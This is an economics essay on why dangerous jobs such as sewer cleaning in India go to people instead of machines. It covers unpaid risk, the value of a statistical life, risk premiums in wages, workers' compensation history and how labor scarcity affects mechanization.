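# When human labor stays cheaper than machines for hazardous work, and who bears the risk

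## What decides whether a dangerous job goes to a person or a machine?

Hazardous work is work with a raised chance of death, injury, illness or psychological harm. Machines could do much of it, and in some places they already do. Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines, and software removes much of the violent material that people post online. Yet people still dig ore with hand tools, cut up ships on beaches, and look at disturbing images all day so that AI systems can learn to recognize them. Economists treat the choice between a person and a machine as a comparison of costs, which depends on wages, the price of the machine, and how much of the harm to workers the employer has to pay for.

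In India, both people and robots clean sewers. On October 8, 2024, three men went to clean a disused sewer at a construction site in Sarojini Nagar, Delhi, without safety equipment. Niyogi (2025), in *A year after sewer deaths, families of manual scavengers still wait*, reports that Babundra Kumar and Ramasrey died that day. Srinath Soren, who had gone in to rescue them, died nine days later. A few months afterwards, at a large Hindu festival in Prayagraj, workers cleaned manholes from above ground, using a screen and joystick to control a robot called Bandicoot. The robot goes down the shaft on a frame, braces itself with four legs and scoops up waste with a bucket on an arm. Its sensors warn the operator of toxic gas. Genrobotic Innovations, the Kerala company that makes Bandicoot, had by then deployed nearly 300 of the robots across India, according to ThePrint's *Kerala start-up is putting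 an end to manual scavenging*.

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance to stay away from the hazard. The distance here is only a few meters, but it separates the operator from the gas. Workers still enter septic tanks even though robots are also in use. On November 24, 2026, three laborers, all about 25 years old, died in a septic tank at an apartment building in Hyderabad. *Contractors Send Workers Into Toxic Septic Tanks Despite Knowing Risks* (Pasham, 2026) describes a common pattern in such deaths, in which one worker goes in and passes out, and others follow to save him. The Indian government counted 498 deaths in sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026, according to NDTV's *Nearly 500 Died While Cleaning Sewers Or Septic Tanks Since 2019*.

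### What a dangerous job costs, and to whom

An employer's private cost is what it pays to get a task done, including any compensation it must pay for harm. Full cost adds the harm that workers, their families and the public bear without payment. Unpaid risk is the expected harm to a worker that neither extra pay nor compensation covers, and it usually makes up most of the difference between the two costs.

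Economists use the value of a statistical life to express a risk of death in money, so that it can be compared with a wage. Suppose each of 500 workers would accept an extra 1-in-500 chance of dying this year for $300, but no less. On average, one of them would die from the added risk, and together they would receive $150,000, which is the value of a statistical life for this group. It is based on what each worker would accept for a small risk, and none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Economists mostly infer the value from pay gaps between safe and dangerous jobs. It tends to rise with income because poorer people have less money to give up for safety.

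In Britain, a death at work costs society £2,264,000, according to *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator. The worker and the family bear £2,012,000 of that, the government £140,900 and the employer £111,200, or about 5 percent. The employer's share is larger for lesser harms, because employers pay for things like sick leave, disrupted production and insurance, while most of the cost of a death is the loss of the life itself. An average case of work-related illness costs £25,900, of which the employer bears £5,200, or a fifth.

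These figures do not measure unpaid risk directly, because HSE's list of costs omits any extra pay workers may have received for danger. Wages may therefore already have covered some of the £2 million. But British employers must carry liability insurance, and where the law is weaker or unenforced, the employer's share is likely to be even smaller.

### The employer's comparison

Take an employer who needs *n* workers for a year. Each gets *w*₀, the wage of an equally skilled safe job, plus a risk premium *a*, the extra pay that the danger commands. Each has a chance *p* of dying during the year, and when a worker dies the employer actually pays compensation *L*. What the law says it owes is beside the point here. The yearly cost of using people is then

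*n*(*w*₀ + *a* + *pL*)

and the yearly cost of a machine that does the same work is

(interest + depreciation) × price + maintenance + operators.

Interest is the yearly cost of the money tied up in the machine, and depreciation is the value the machine loses each year. A $100,000 machine that lasts ten years and is bought with a loan at 8 percent costs roughly $18,000 a year before repairs and operation. The calculation also includes the cost of operators because many machines, including Bandicoot, still need someone at the controls.

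To get from private cost to full cost, replace what the employer pays for the danger, *a* + *pL*, with what the danger is worth, *pV*, where *V* is the value of a statistical life. People then cost *n*(*w*₀ + *pV*), and the unpaid risk for each worker is *pV* − *a* − *pL*. (For simplicity this leaves out nonfatal injuries and the public's share, such as hospital bills.)

Full cost leaves out the premium, even though the employer pays it, because including it would count the same harm twice. The premium pays the worker for bearing the harm, so it only changes who bears the loss. If a worker values the harm at $300 a year and gets $100 extra for it, the employer bears $100 and the worker $200, but the total is still $300. Compensation also shifts the loss without changing the total.

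In an invented example, ten workers could each earn $1,800 a year in a safe job. The dangerous job pays $100 more but kills one worker in 500 each year. The employer pays $2,000 to the family of each worker who dies, and *V* is $150,000. Expected compensation is $4 per worker, so private cost is 10 × (1,800 + 100 + 4) = $19,040. Expected harm is $300 per worker, so full cost is 10 × (1,800 + 300) = $21,000. The $1,960 difference is unpaid risk, or $196 per worker.

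Now offer this employer one of two machines, and let *V* also take a value more typical of a rich country, $10 million:

| Machine's yearly cost | Private cost of people: $19,040 | Full cost, *V* = $150,000: $21,000 | Full cost, *V* = $10 million: $218,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | People cheaper | Machine cheaper | Machine cheaper |
| $40,000 | People cheaper | People cheaper | Machine cheaper |

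An employer that counts only its own costs will reject both machines. Rejecting the $20,000 machine is a mistake for society even at the low local value of risk, because the employer saves $960 a year while workers bear $1,960 of uncompensated risk. People remain cheaper than the $40,000 machine even when their risk is counted at the local value. That machine becomes cheaper once *V* passes $1.1 million, which is less than the £1,694,000 that HSE puts on the human cost of one death, so the result depends on whose value is used, which is a moral question as well as an economic one.

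Wages alone can decide whether a person or a machine does the job. If the safe wage rises to $50,000, ten workers cost $500,000 before anyone counts the danger, so either machine is far cheaper. When a machine does a job in a rich country that people do by hand in a poor one, that difference doesn't by itself show that the rich country's employers or laws put more weight on life. They may do so, but the wage gap alone would produce the same pattern.

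The example also suggests that compensation can be a weak incentive when deaths are rare. Tripling *L* to $6,000 would add only $80 to the employer's yearly bill. *L* would have to exceed $50,000, twenty-five times its starting value, before the $20,000 machine became the cheaper choice. If harnesses and gas detectors halved the risk, they would avoid $150 of harm per worker each year but save the employer only $2 per worker in expected compensation, unless the safer job also let it cut the premium. Because expected compensation is so low, an employer may decline both to buy a machine and to protect the people who do the work instead.

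### Three explanations for using people

An employer may give a dangerous job to people because no adequate machine exists, because people are cheaper even at full cost, or because people look cheaper while someone else bears the harm. Better engineering helps in the first case, and making employers pay for the harm helps in the last. Where people are cheaper even at full cost, only higher wages, cheaper machines or a higher value on the workers' lives will change the result. India's sewers offer some evidence for each case.

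A dangerous job may go to a person because no machine can do it adequately. This was true of many Indian sewers until recently, and it is still true of some. Suction machines pump out liquid sludge but leave solid residue in the pipe, and the big cleaning trucks cannot get into narrow settlements, according to WGBH's *A robot might take his job and that's good news* (2019). Ashok Kumar, a junior engineer in Panchkula, Haryana, told ThePrint much the same about the villages there, where workers had until recently gone down manholes with long shovels. He said a sewer-cleaning robot could clean a village's whole line in about 10 days instead of months, though people still carried the waste to the dump.

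A machine may also exist but be unavailable where it is needed. Chronicle India's *Social Audit Exposes Safety Failures in Sewer Cleaning Deaths* (2025) summarizes a government audit of 54 deaths in 2022 and 2023, in 47 of which the workers had no access to machines or safety gear. This is good evidence about conditions at the sites, but it doesn't establish why the equipment was missing. By 2022, the lack of a suitable design was no longer a sufficient explanation.

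**Low wages and low local values of risk.** Deccan Chronicle's *Thanjavur* reports that in 2018 the town of Kumbakonam, in Tamil Nadu, spent Rs 150,000 a year on cleaning 500 manholes by hand, or Rs 300 each. A manhole-cleaning robot cost Rs 1.7 million, but its maker supplied it for Rs 900,000, which Indian Oil, a state-owned company, paid. Pradeep Kumar, the official behind the purchase, expected to recover the money in five or six years.

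His estimate relies on the discount and omits interest, repairs and the wages of the three people who were to run the machine. At the list price, assuming a ten-year life and 8 percent interest, the robot costs about Rs 3 lakh a year before wages, twice the cost of cleaning by hand. An official spending the town's own money would probably have kept the workers if private cost were the only consideration.

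At full cost, the robot is about Rs 1.5 lakh a year more expensive than human workers. If one counts a death at Rs 30 lakh, the compensation that India's Supreme Court set in 2023, the robot would make up that difference by preventing one death every 20 years. Including the cost of operators and repairs would mean it had to prevent deaths more often. With a higher value on life, preventing rarer deaths would be enough. Whether people were cheaper in Kumbakonam therefore depends on the small probability of a worker dying on the job, which nobody seems to have measured.

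The probability is also uncertain at the national level. The government recorded 16 deaths in the first half of 2026. *55 dead in five months* (Bhoomi, 2026) reports that the Dalit Adivasi Shakti Adhikar Manch, an advocacy group, counted more than three times as many over a slightly shorter period. Such gaps are common in data on workplace harm. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar et al., 2026), a review of how roboticists justify their machines, cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70 percent of injuries at work. Some workers are afraid to report, some cannot afford time off, and some never connect an illness with their job. An employer or ministry that relies on the recorded figures will therefore underestimate the cost of human labor.

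In India, the families of sanitation workers who die in sewers and septic tanks usually receive compensation. Of 622 deaths since 2017, families received full payment in 539 cases, partial payment in 25 and nothing in 52, while officials closed the other six, according to government data in ThePrint's *622 sanitation workers died in sewers, septic tanks across India*. But payment can be slow. *31 Sewer And Septic Tank Cleaning Deaths Reported In 2026* (Pandey, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the official count for the year had reached 31 deaths, and families had received full compensation in only nine. Families presumably receive nothing when a death is never officially recorded.

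Who pays also matters. Niyogi reports that Delhi's public agencies give sewer work to the private contractors who bid lowest, and that recruiters then look for men in informal settlements. These contractors and recruiters form an outsourcing chain between the worker and the agency that uses the work. If the state compensates the family of a man hired by a contractor, the *L* in the contractor's calculation may be close to zero. A contractor who allowed for the full risk, by renting a machine or buying harnesses, would have to bid higher and might lose the job. In *Still Cleaning With Bare Hands*, a commentary on the government audit, the law student Roy argues that hiring through middlemen also shields the public bodies at the top of the chain from liability.

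A higher *L* may make a difference. Rashid Karimbanakkal, a co-founder of Genrobotic Innovations, told ThePrint that the 2023 judgment, which raised compensation from Rs 10 lakh to Rs 30 lakh, pushed municipalities toward machines. He sells the machines, and government programs to modernize sanitation were already under way, so his account is weak evidence that the judgment caused the shift. If he is right, then judging by the arithmetic above, officials may have responded to the publicity and legal attention as much as to the money.

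### What the comparison omits

The formula assumes steady work all year, but much dangerous work comes in bursts. Rahmat Ali, who cleans drains in Delhi, told Niyogi that there was sometimes no work "for days, even months". An employer who hires by the job pays nothing between jobs, while the owner of a machine pays interest all year. Uncertain demand also favors hiring people, because a contractor who might lose the next tender can stop hiring at once but cannot easily reverse the purchase of a machine built to last a decade. Both factors apply even when a machine is cheaper on yearly averages.

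A large user can spread a robot's price over more manholes. Panaji, the capital of Goa, bought a Bandicoot that can clean five or six manholes a day, according to Gomantak Times' *Robot to clean Panjim's sewer manholes*. At that rate, one robot would clean Kumbakonam's 500 manholes in about three months and sit idle for the rest of the year. If it worked 250 days of the year, it would clean nearly 1,400, and the capital cost at the 2018 list price would fall to about Rs 220 a manhole, compared with Rs 300 for cleaning by hand. That leaves little for operators and repairs, but several towns sharing one robot could face a different choice from a town buying its own.

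Buyers who can't get credit may be unable to buy a machine even if it would pay for itself. Kumbakonam needed charity from an oil company to get one. In August 2023, Delhi's water board acknowledged that 189 contractors who supplied sewer-cleaning machines were in "critical condition" because of unpaid bills. Laborers can go unpaid too, but they don't have truck loans to repay. When machines fail in Delhi, Niyogi writes, workers enter the sewers instead.

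The formula also assumes that a person and a machine do the job equally well, but the machine may do it better. Amol Kulkarni, an engineer in the city of Chhatrapati Sambhaji Nagar, told ThePrint that vehicle-mounted Bandicoot robots saved the city Rs 2 to 3 crore (20 to 30 million rupees) a year by reducing the need to dig up main lines to reach blockages. The city had mostly used older machines before, so his figure does not compare robots with people, but a saving of that size could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

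Illness that appears years later is harder to include. A man who breathes sewer gas or silica dust today may fall ill long after he has left his employer, who then pays nothing. HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025) puts the yearly cost at £22.9 billion, of which individuals bear £13.4 billion, but excludes diseases such as cancer that take years to develop. Where slow disease harms more people than accidents do, a formula that counts only the yearly chance of death will badly understate the full cost of using people.

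Machines can also cause harm, which a fair comparison has to count. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* describes research by Gihleb and colleagues on American regions with more and fewer industrial robots. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, but also with 10.5 percent more deaths from drugs and alcohol and 14.9 percent more days of poor mental health. In Germany, robots brought a similar physical benefit with no measurable damage to mental health, probably because workers in robot-using industries mostly kept their jobs, often after retraining. The American deaths may therefore have more to do with how people lost work than with the robots themselves.

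Automation can also hide human work. Nakajima and colleagues point to the technicians who take over driverless cars remotely when the software gets stuck, and to the people who label data and screen posts for technology companies. The "operators" term in the machine's cost should include all these workers and any harm the work does to them.

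## Does higher pay make up for danger, and who pays for injuries?

Employers can pay for danger in advance, through the risk premium in wages, or after an accident, through compensation. If the two together matched the expected harm, workers would be fully paid for the risk. Economists have long argued that competition for workers pushes wages toward that level. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that coal miners around Newcastle commonly earned about twice as much as ordinary laborers, and he attributed the difference to the hardship and dirtiness of the work.

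The American economist Sherwin Rosen turned this idea into a formal model in the 1970s. *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* (Leeth, 2012) explains it by imagining that safe and dangerous jobs pay the same. Everyone would apply for the safe jobs, so employers with dangerous ones would have to offer more. A factory that can remove hazards cheaply would do so and pay the lower wage. A logging company, for which safety is expensive, would keep more of the danger and pay extra to the workers who mind it least. Each employer would add safety until a little more would cost as much as it saved in wages. At that point, the extra pay for a small risk equals both the cost of removing that risk and the amount workers want for bearing it.

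W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has spent much of his career estimating that gap. If workers accept $300 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $300 ÷ (1/10,000), or $3 million. Researchers rarely see such a choice directly, so they compare many workers at once:

ln(wage) = *b* × (deaths per 100,000 workers) + effects of education, experience, region and so on

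Here *b* is roughly the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000 workers. Multiplying *b* by yearly pay and by 100,000 gives the value of a statistical life. If *b* is 0.0029 and yearly pay is $40,000, the premium is $116 a year and the value of a statistical life is $11.6 million. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies of this general kind from ten countries.

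### Who gets the premium

The model works only if workers know the risks, have other jobs to go to, and face employers who compete for them. Knowledge is the easiest condition to test, because researchers can compare what people expect with the records. In *Get Rich or Die Tryin’*, Shrestha (2020) surveyed 3,319 Nepalis who were applying for passports in Kathmandu in January 2015 and planned to work in Malaysia or the Persian Gulf. The median first-time migrant expected a death rate eight times the true one, and the median returning migrant expected one more than four times the true rate, although officials had worried that such migrants underestimated the danger.

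Shrestha then gave randomly chosen applicants real figures on wages abroad, on deaths among migrants from a particular district, or on both. Figures from a district with few deaths lowered the death rate that first-timers expected by 26 percent. Three months later, about 31 percent of those who got no information had left, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among first-timers shown the low death figures. Wage figures lowered expected earnings and made first-timers 5 to 6 points less likely to leave. These choices implied a value of a statistical life of about $300,000, but the estimate was so uncertain that Shrestha could not rule out zero.

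Workers who overestimate a danger should demand more pay than the true risk warrants, so overestimation cannot explain low pay for risky work. It does distort estimates of how much pay workers require to accept a risk. If workers accept an extra $300 for a job they believe carries an 8 in 10,000 risk of death, they are accepting $375,000 per expected death. A researcher who uses the true risk of 1 in 10,000 would calculate $3 million.

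Workers may underestimate new hazards. *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk* found that full-time American workers earned $24 a week more in jobs with a 1-in-1,000 higher risk of death from COVID-19. Over a year, that implies a value of about $1.25 million per life, while the usual American estimates are nearer $10 million. Perhaps workers did not know which jobs were deadliest, or wages had not had time to adjust. Slow diseases raise the same problem, because workers cannot bargain for extra pay for breathing dust if nobody has told them it is harmful.

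Having other jobs to go to may matter more. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects that the theory assumes full employment, so that nobody would want to swap jobs with anyone whose work they could do. Where unemployment is high, workers who turn down a dangerous job may not find another, so they will accept it for a smaller premium or none.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Viscusi himself. Hersch and Viscusi (2010), in *Immigrant Status and the Value of Statistical Life*, found that Mexican immigrants to the United States faced a much higher risk of death at work than native workers and got no extra pay for it. Their fatality rates were more than a third higher than other workers', according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Value of life study shows Mexican immigrants fare far worse*. Immigrants from other countries faced no greater risk than native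 workers and received substantial extra pay for the risk they took.

Matthew Hall and Emily Greenman found that undocumented Mexican workers received effectively no premium for dangerous work, while legal Mexican immigrants and most native groups received one, according to Claims Journal (2014). This suggests that bargaining position is the cause, since an undocumented worker cannot easily complain, sue, or move to an employer who checks papers. Hersch and Viscusi found that Mexican immigrants who did not understand English fared especially badly, which could mean that they missed safety warnings or that fewer jobs were open to them.

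Some estimates of the extra pay for dangerous work are negative. The Economic Policy Institute's *Impact of risk on wages for immigrants and nonimmigrants* reproduces figures that Viscusi published with Nick Marquiss, in which each added unit of fatality risk was associated with 0.29 percent higher pay for nonimmigrants and 0.46 to 0.48 percent lower pay for Mexican immigrants. The worst jobs open to these immigrants are probably both risky and badly paid, and the statistical controls probably don't account for everything that pushes people into them. Employers are unlikely to be cutting wages because a job is dangerous.

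Competition between employers is hard to observe directly, but it is absent in many Gulf states, which tie a worker's visa to a single employer. A Nepali who finds the job more dangerous than promised cannot take a better offer from another employer. Shrestha adds that recruiters earn their commission only when someone leaves for work abroad, and that they commonly admit that employers break many of the contracts. The worker therefore has to negotiate any extra pay for danger before seeing the site, and the employer may not honor the agreement.

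There is much less evidence on informal workers, because wage studies need records of both pay and deaths. Few such records exist for the men whom contractors hire by the day to clean Delhi's sewers. Undocumented workers in the United States are probably the most similar group that economists have studied, and the results give little reason to expect that informal workers elsewhere receive an adequate premium for dangerous work.

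### What the estimates are worth in poor countries

Few poor countries have the data for wage studies, so economists often start from an American value and scale it by income:

*V*(country) = *V*(US) × (country's income per person ÷ US income per person)^*e*

The exponent *e*, the income elasticity, is the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1 percent. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi used surveys in which people weigh money against small risks to estimate it at about 1.0 for poorer countries and 0.55 for richer ones. With an American value of $9.6 million, incomes from 2015 and *e* = 1, the value is $107,000 for the average low-income country, $420,000 for the average lower-middle-income country and $6.4 million for the average high-income country. India's value is about $275,000, several times the Rs 30 lakh (roughly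 $36,000) that its Supreme Court set as compensation for a death in a sewer.

These extrapolations depend heavily on the exponent *e*. The average for low-income countries would be $931,000 if *e* were 0.52, and about $1,000 if it were 2. An official could therefore justify very different levels of spending on safety by choosing a different *e*.

Direct observations from poor countries are therefore valuable even when imperfect. Sierra Leone's international airport lies across the water from the capital, Freetown, and travelers could cross by ferry, helicopter, hovercraft or water taxi, which differed in price and risk of death. *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* used their choices to estimate the value of a statistical life at $577,000 for African travelers and $924,000 for others. The African figure is over five times what the scaling method gives for an average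 low-income country. But air travelers are usually much richer than manual laborers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much pay a Sierra Leonean miner would accept for dangerous work.

Wage studies have problems even where the data are good. People who can command high pay tend to give up some of it for safer jobs, which makes dangerous work look badly paid. Aldy (2019), in *Birds of a Feather*, found that standard models could produce negative values of a statistical life, depending on which controls he included. He got stable results by relating the difference in pay between spouses to the difference in their job risks, since spouses tend to be alike in ways that surveys don't measure.

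Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, defend the theory on other grounds. They argue that some jobs are better than others in both pay and conditions, and that workers find them partly by luck. Comparing pay across jobs therefore mixes lucky workers with unlucky ones and hides how much pay each would give up for safety. Following the same people from job to job does not necessarily solve this. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, studied Brazilian employment records from 2003 to 2010 and found that the usual ways of tracking workers made the downward bias in the estimated premium worse. When they allowed for differences between workplaces, a premium appeared. For prime-age men, the implied value of a statistical life was about 330,000 reais, or 42 years' work at the average wage.

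Other errors inflate the estimates. Journals and researchers are less willing to publish a low or negative value than a plausible one, and researchers outside the United States seem to judge plausibility by American figures. Published wage-based estimates from other countries average $15.6 million, more than the American average of $13.0 million, although the workers studied earn about 30 percent less. A 1980 review by the economist Charles Brown, quoted in *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*, found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". That still seems fair. The better methods make it likely that many workers with formal jobs get some premium, but they do not support the theory for people who have no other work available.

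### From lawsuits to insurance

Until the 1910s, an American worker hurt on the job usually had to show that his employer had been negligent to win damages. He could still lose if the danger was a normal part of the work, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had been careless himself. The first defense, known as assumption of risk, relied on the theory that higher pay makes up for danger, so a steeplejack's wages supposedly already covered his chance of falling.

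Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, gathered surveys of what the families of workers killed in accidents received. About 43 percent got nothing from the employer. The average payment, including families that got nothing, was 56 percent of one year's earnings, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. In one Pennsylvania sample, accident expenses exceeded the employer's payment for 66 percent of families.

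Higher wages made up for at least part of the risk for some workers. Extra pay in riskier industries covered 63 percent of the added expected loss of income in Kansas in the 1880s, 38 percent in Maine in 1890 and 220 percent in California. Fishback and Kantor found no extra pay for danger among women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey, possibly because the danger varied less between their jobs. These percentages count only lost income, so even the California figure leaves out the value workers placed on their own lives.

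Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states adopted workers' compensation. Under these laws, employers pay set benefits for any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and workers generally give up the right to sue. New Jersey's law gave a widow with children 45 percent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, a total of about two and a half years of his income. By 1915, only 2.9 percent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut received nothing (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*).

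Many workers paid for these benefits themselves through lower wages. In coal mining, hourly earnings fell by about $1.72 for every $1 rise in expected benefits. Insurance cost employers about $1.67 per $1 of benefits, so the fall in miners' wages covered the full cost. Lumber workers lost between $0.69 and $1.04 for the same increase, while unionized building workers had no measurable loss. In the cost formula, compensation rose and the risk premium fell, so the private cost of using miners stayed about the same, and mine owners would have had little new reason to choose machines.

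Miners may still have gained from trading wages for benefits. Fishback and Kantor argue that families could not buy enough insurance and so had to keep costly savings in case of an accident, which made a guaranteed benefit worth more to them than its average payout. Viscusi and Moore (1987), in *Workers' Compensation*, found a similar trade in 1977 data and concluded that benefits were still too low to insure workers' incomes properly.

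The new system's effect on safety depended partly on how insurers set their prices. For example, a large insurance pool might include two sawmills, one with a death every five years on average and the other with one every twenty. If each death costs the insurer $100,000, expected claims are $20,000 a year for the first mill and $5,000 for the second. Under a flat premium, both mills pay the pool's average, so if the more dangerous mill spends $10,000 a year on guards and supervision to match the other's death rate, its premium barely changes. Under experience rating, which bases each mill's premium on its own record, the same spending cuts its premium by $15,000 a year.

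Experience rating works less well for small firms, because a crew of ten can go decades without a death by luck alone. Insurers therefore base small firms' premiums largely on industry averages, and Leeth notes that these firms have weaker financial reasons to improve safety. Small firms do much of the hazardous work in outsourcing chains.

The evidence that workers' compensation reduces deaths is mixed. Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimated from American data for the early 1980s that fatality rates would be more than 20 percent higher without it. Every state had such a system by then, so they extrapolated the figure from differences in benefits rather than comparing places with and without compensation. A study by James Chelius of the period when states were adopting the laws found that they reduced deaths from machinery, but a later reanalysis with different controls found a smaller effect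 that could have been zero.

In coal mining, Price Fishback found the reverse. He compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation laws were associated with a 28 percent higher death rate, after allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. Fishback and Kantor attribute this to the way miners worked. Mines paid them by the ton, so a man earned more if he finished loading his car before propping the roof. Once he could count on compensation, he had less to lose by taking that risk. Supervisors could easily watch a factory floor, but checking scattered rooms underground all day would have cost the company more than the extra claims. Better reporting of deaths may account for part of the increase.

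Fishback and Kantor conclude too quickly that the miners, having chosen to trade safety for earnings, were no worse off. The same laws came with lower hourly pay in coal, so some men may have hurried to make up the loss. Either way, the mining and machinery results are compatible, because making employers pay for accidents prevents those that employers can prevent cheaply. Where workers control the danger and are paid for speed, changing how they are paid may do more good.

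Employers can also lower their insurance premiums without making work safer. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) studied American accident investigations and found that when states raised mandatory benefits, workers received more extra pay for the risk of dying in tasks outside their official duties. They take this as a sign that firms were listing people under safer job titles to lower their insurance bills. Other firms classify employees as independent contractors, whom workers' compensation usually doesn't cover. In the United States, workers' compensation now covers only about a fifth of the financial cost of work injuries and illnesses, and workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest.

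### When a death costs the employer little

Before the Civil War, some employers in the American South gave dangerous work to free Irish immigrants because they lost valuable property if an enslaved worker died, while an immigrant's death cost them almost nothing. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted described two cases in *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856). A Virginia planter had hired an Irish gang to drain land because he thought the work was too dangerous for people he owned. At a landing on the Alabama River, Olmsted watched enslaved men send cotton bales down a steep slide to Irishmen on the boat below. The mate told him that if the Irish fell overboard or broke their backs, "nobody loses anything".

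The arithmetic supports the mate's account. By 1860, a young enslaved man sold for around $1,800 in New Orleans. If a job carried a 1-in-50 chance of death each year, his owner could expect to lose $36 a year by assigning him to it, while a contractor who hired Irishmen by the day would lose nothing if one died. Using Irishmen instead may even have raised the number of deaths, because yellow fever was common around southern ports and swamps, and newcomers lacked the immunity that many local people had acquired in childhood.

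Histories of slavery do not support the claim that slaveholders generally kept enslaved people out of danger. Robert Starobin's *Industrial Slavery in the Old South* (1970) describes enslaved people working in coal mines, ironworks and railroad construction. Sharon Ann Murphy's *Investing in Life* (2010), a history of American life insurance, shows that owners insured enslaved workers they hired out to such industries. An owner who could insure against the loss, or charge more for the hire, had less reason to avoid the risk. Planters who hired Irish gangs to dig ditches also had a motive unrelated to danger, which was to keep enslaved workers in the cotton fields.

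After the Civil War, southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations. The lessee paid a fee and had to feed and guard the prisoners, but lost no purchase price when one died. The title of Matthew Mancini's history, *One Dies, Get Another* (1996), comes from an 1883 remark in which a southerner contrasted leased convicts with enslaved people, whom an owner could afford to look after. David Oshinsky's *Worse Than Slavery* (1996) reports that 126 of Mississippi's 735 Black state convicts, about one in six, died in 1882.

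Those deaths had other causes besides the low cost of replacing prisoners. Some prisoners arrived sick from filthy county jails, and racism made officials slow to act on what inspectors told them. Alex Lichtenstein's *Twice the Work of Free Labor* (1996) also shows why Georgia's industrialists prized convicts, who could not quit and could be forced to work steadily. When an experienced prisoner died, the mining company's loss was the trouble of training another man.

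## Does cheap labor slow the arrival of machines?

When a convict miner died, the mining company only had to train another, so it had little reason to look for a machine. By the same logic, employers should turn to machines when workers become scarce and expensive. John Hicks, a British economist, argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a rise in the price of labor also pushes inventors to find ways of using less of it. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used this idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones, who could hire workers more cheaply.

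Robert Allen, another economic historian, has made a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant it saved less money. If Hicks was right, cheap labor can both lead employers to choose workers over existing machines and leave engineers without customers for better ones.

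### Why theory gives no general answer

Expensive labor also has effects that work against machines. It cuts firms' profits, and it shrinks the workforce that would use a new tool. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, works out which effect wins. Let *Y* be output, *L* the number of workers and *θ* the level of technology. The answer depends on what better technology does to the marginal product of labor, which is the output that one more worker adds:

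- If ∂²*Y*/∂*L*∂*θ* < 0, better technology lowers the marginal product of labor, and scarcity encourages it.
- If ∂²*Y*/∂*L*∂*θ* > 0, better technology raises the marginal product of labor, and scarcity discourages it.

The same expression also measures how the gain from better technology changes with the number of workers. If the expression is negative, the gain grows as the number of workers falls.

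In a hypothetical mine, a loading machine costs $9,000 a year and does the work of four men with shovels. At an annual wage of $2,000, it saves $8,000 in wages, which is less than it costs. If a labor shortage pushes the wage to $2,500, it saves $10,000, and the mine buys it. A better hand drill, by contrast, is worth more when there are more workers to use it. If it costs $50,000 to develop and raises each driller's output by $100 in its first year, it recovers its cost within that year at a mine with 600 drillers but not at one with 400.

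In most standard models of economic growth, technology resembles the drill, so scarce labor slows progress. In models where machines take over tasks from people, Acemoglu finds that technology tends to resemble the loading machine. Most machines that keep people away from danger do so by taking over their tasks. Protective equipment is closer to the drill, because the return on designing a better gas detector grows with the number of people who go down sewers. A shortage of workers could therefore speed up the development of robots while reducing the incentive to develop better safety gear.

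In a competitive labor market, a legally required wage increase affects the choice of technology in the same way as a fall in the number of workers. Making employers pay for deaths should have a similar effect, since compensation, like a higher wage, makes workers more expensive. But an employer can reduce its compensation bill by making the job safer, so it may buy harnesses instead of a robot.

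### What employers did when workers left

Buying machines may also cause workers to leave, so comparing places with many workers to places with few proves little. Economists instead look for events that removed workers for reasons unrelated to machines.

The Bracero program brought Mexican seasonal workers to American farms from 1942 to 1964, nearly half a million a year at its height. The US government ended it to raise wages and employment for American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied on braceros to different degrees, and could not rule out that ending the program had no effect on the labor market. Between 1964 and 1969, farm wages rose about 14 percent in states that lost braceros, whether many or few, and about 21 percent in states that had never had any, according to NBER's *The Effects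 of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017). If the policy had worked as intended, wages would have risen fastest in the states that lost the most workers.

Farmers instead mechanized tomatoes, sugar beets and cotton faster than before, and output of tomatoes and cotton fell only modestly and briefly. Output tended to fall more, and for longer, for crops that had no advanced machine.

Work on the tomato harvester began before the shortage. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, had started selecting tomatoes tough enough for machine handling decades earlier, and by 1949 engineers there were designing a harvester for them, according to Miyao and Hartsough (2010). The end of the program hastened the harvester's spread, but the university had worked on it while labor was still plentiful. This supports the view that scarcity speeds adoption, but offers little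 support for Hicks's claim about invention. It also suggests that research funded by someone other than the employer can produce a machine before employers have much reason to want one.

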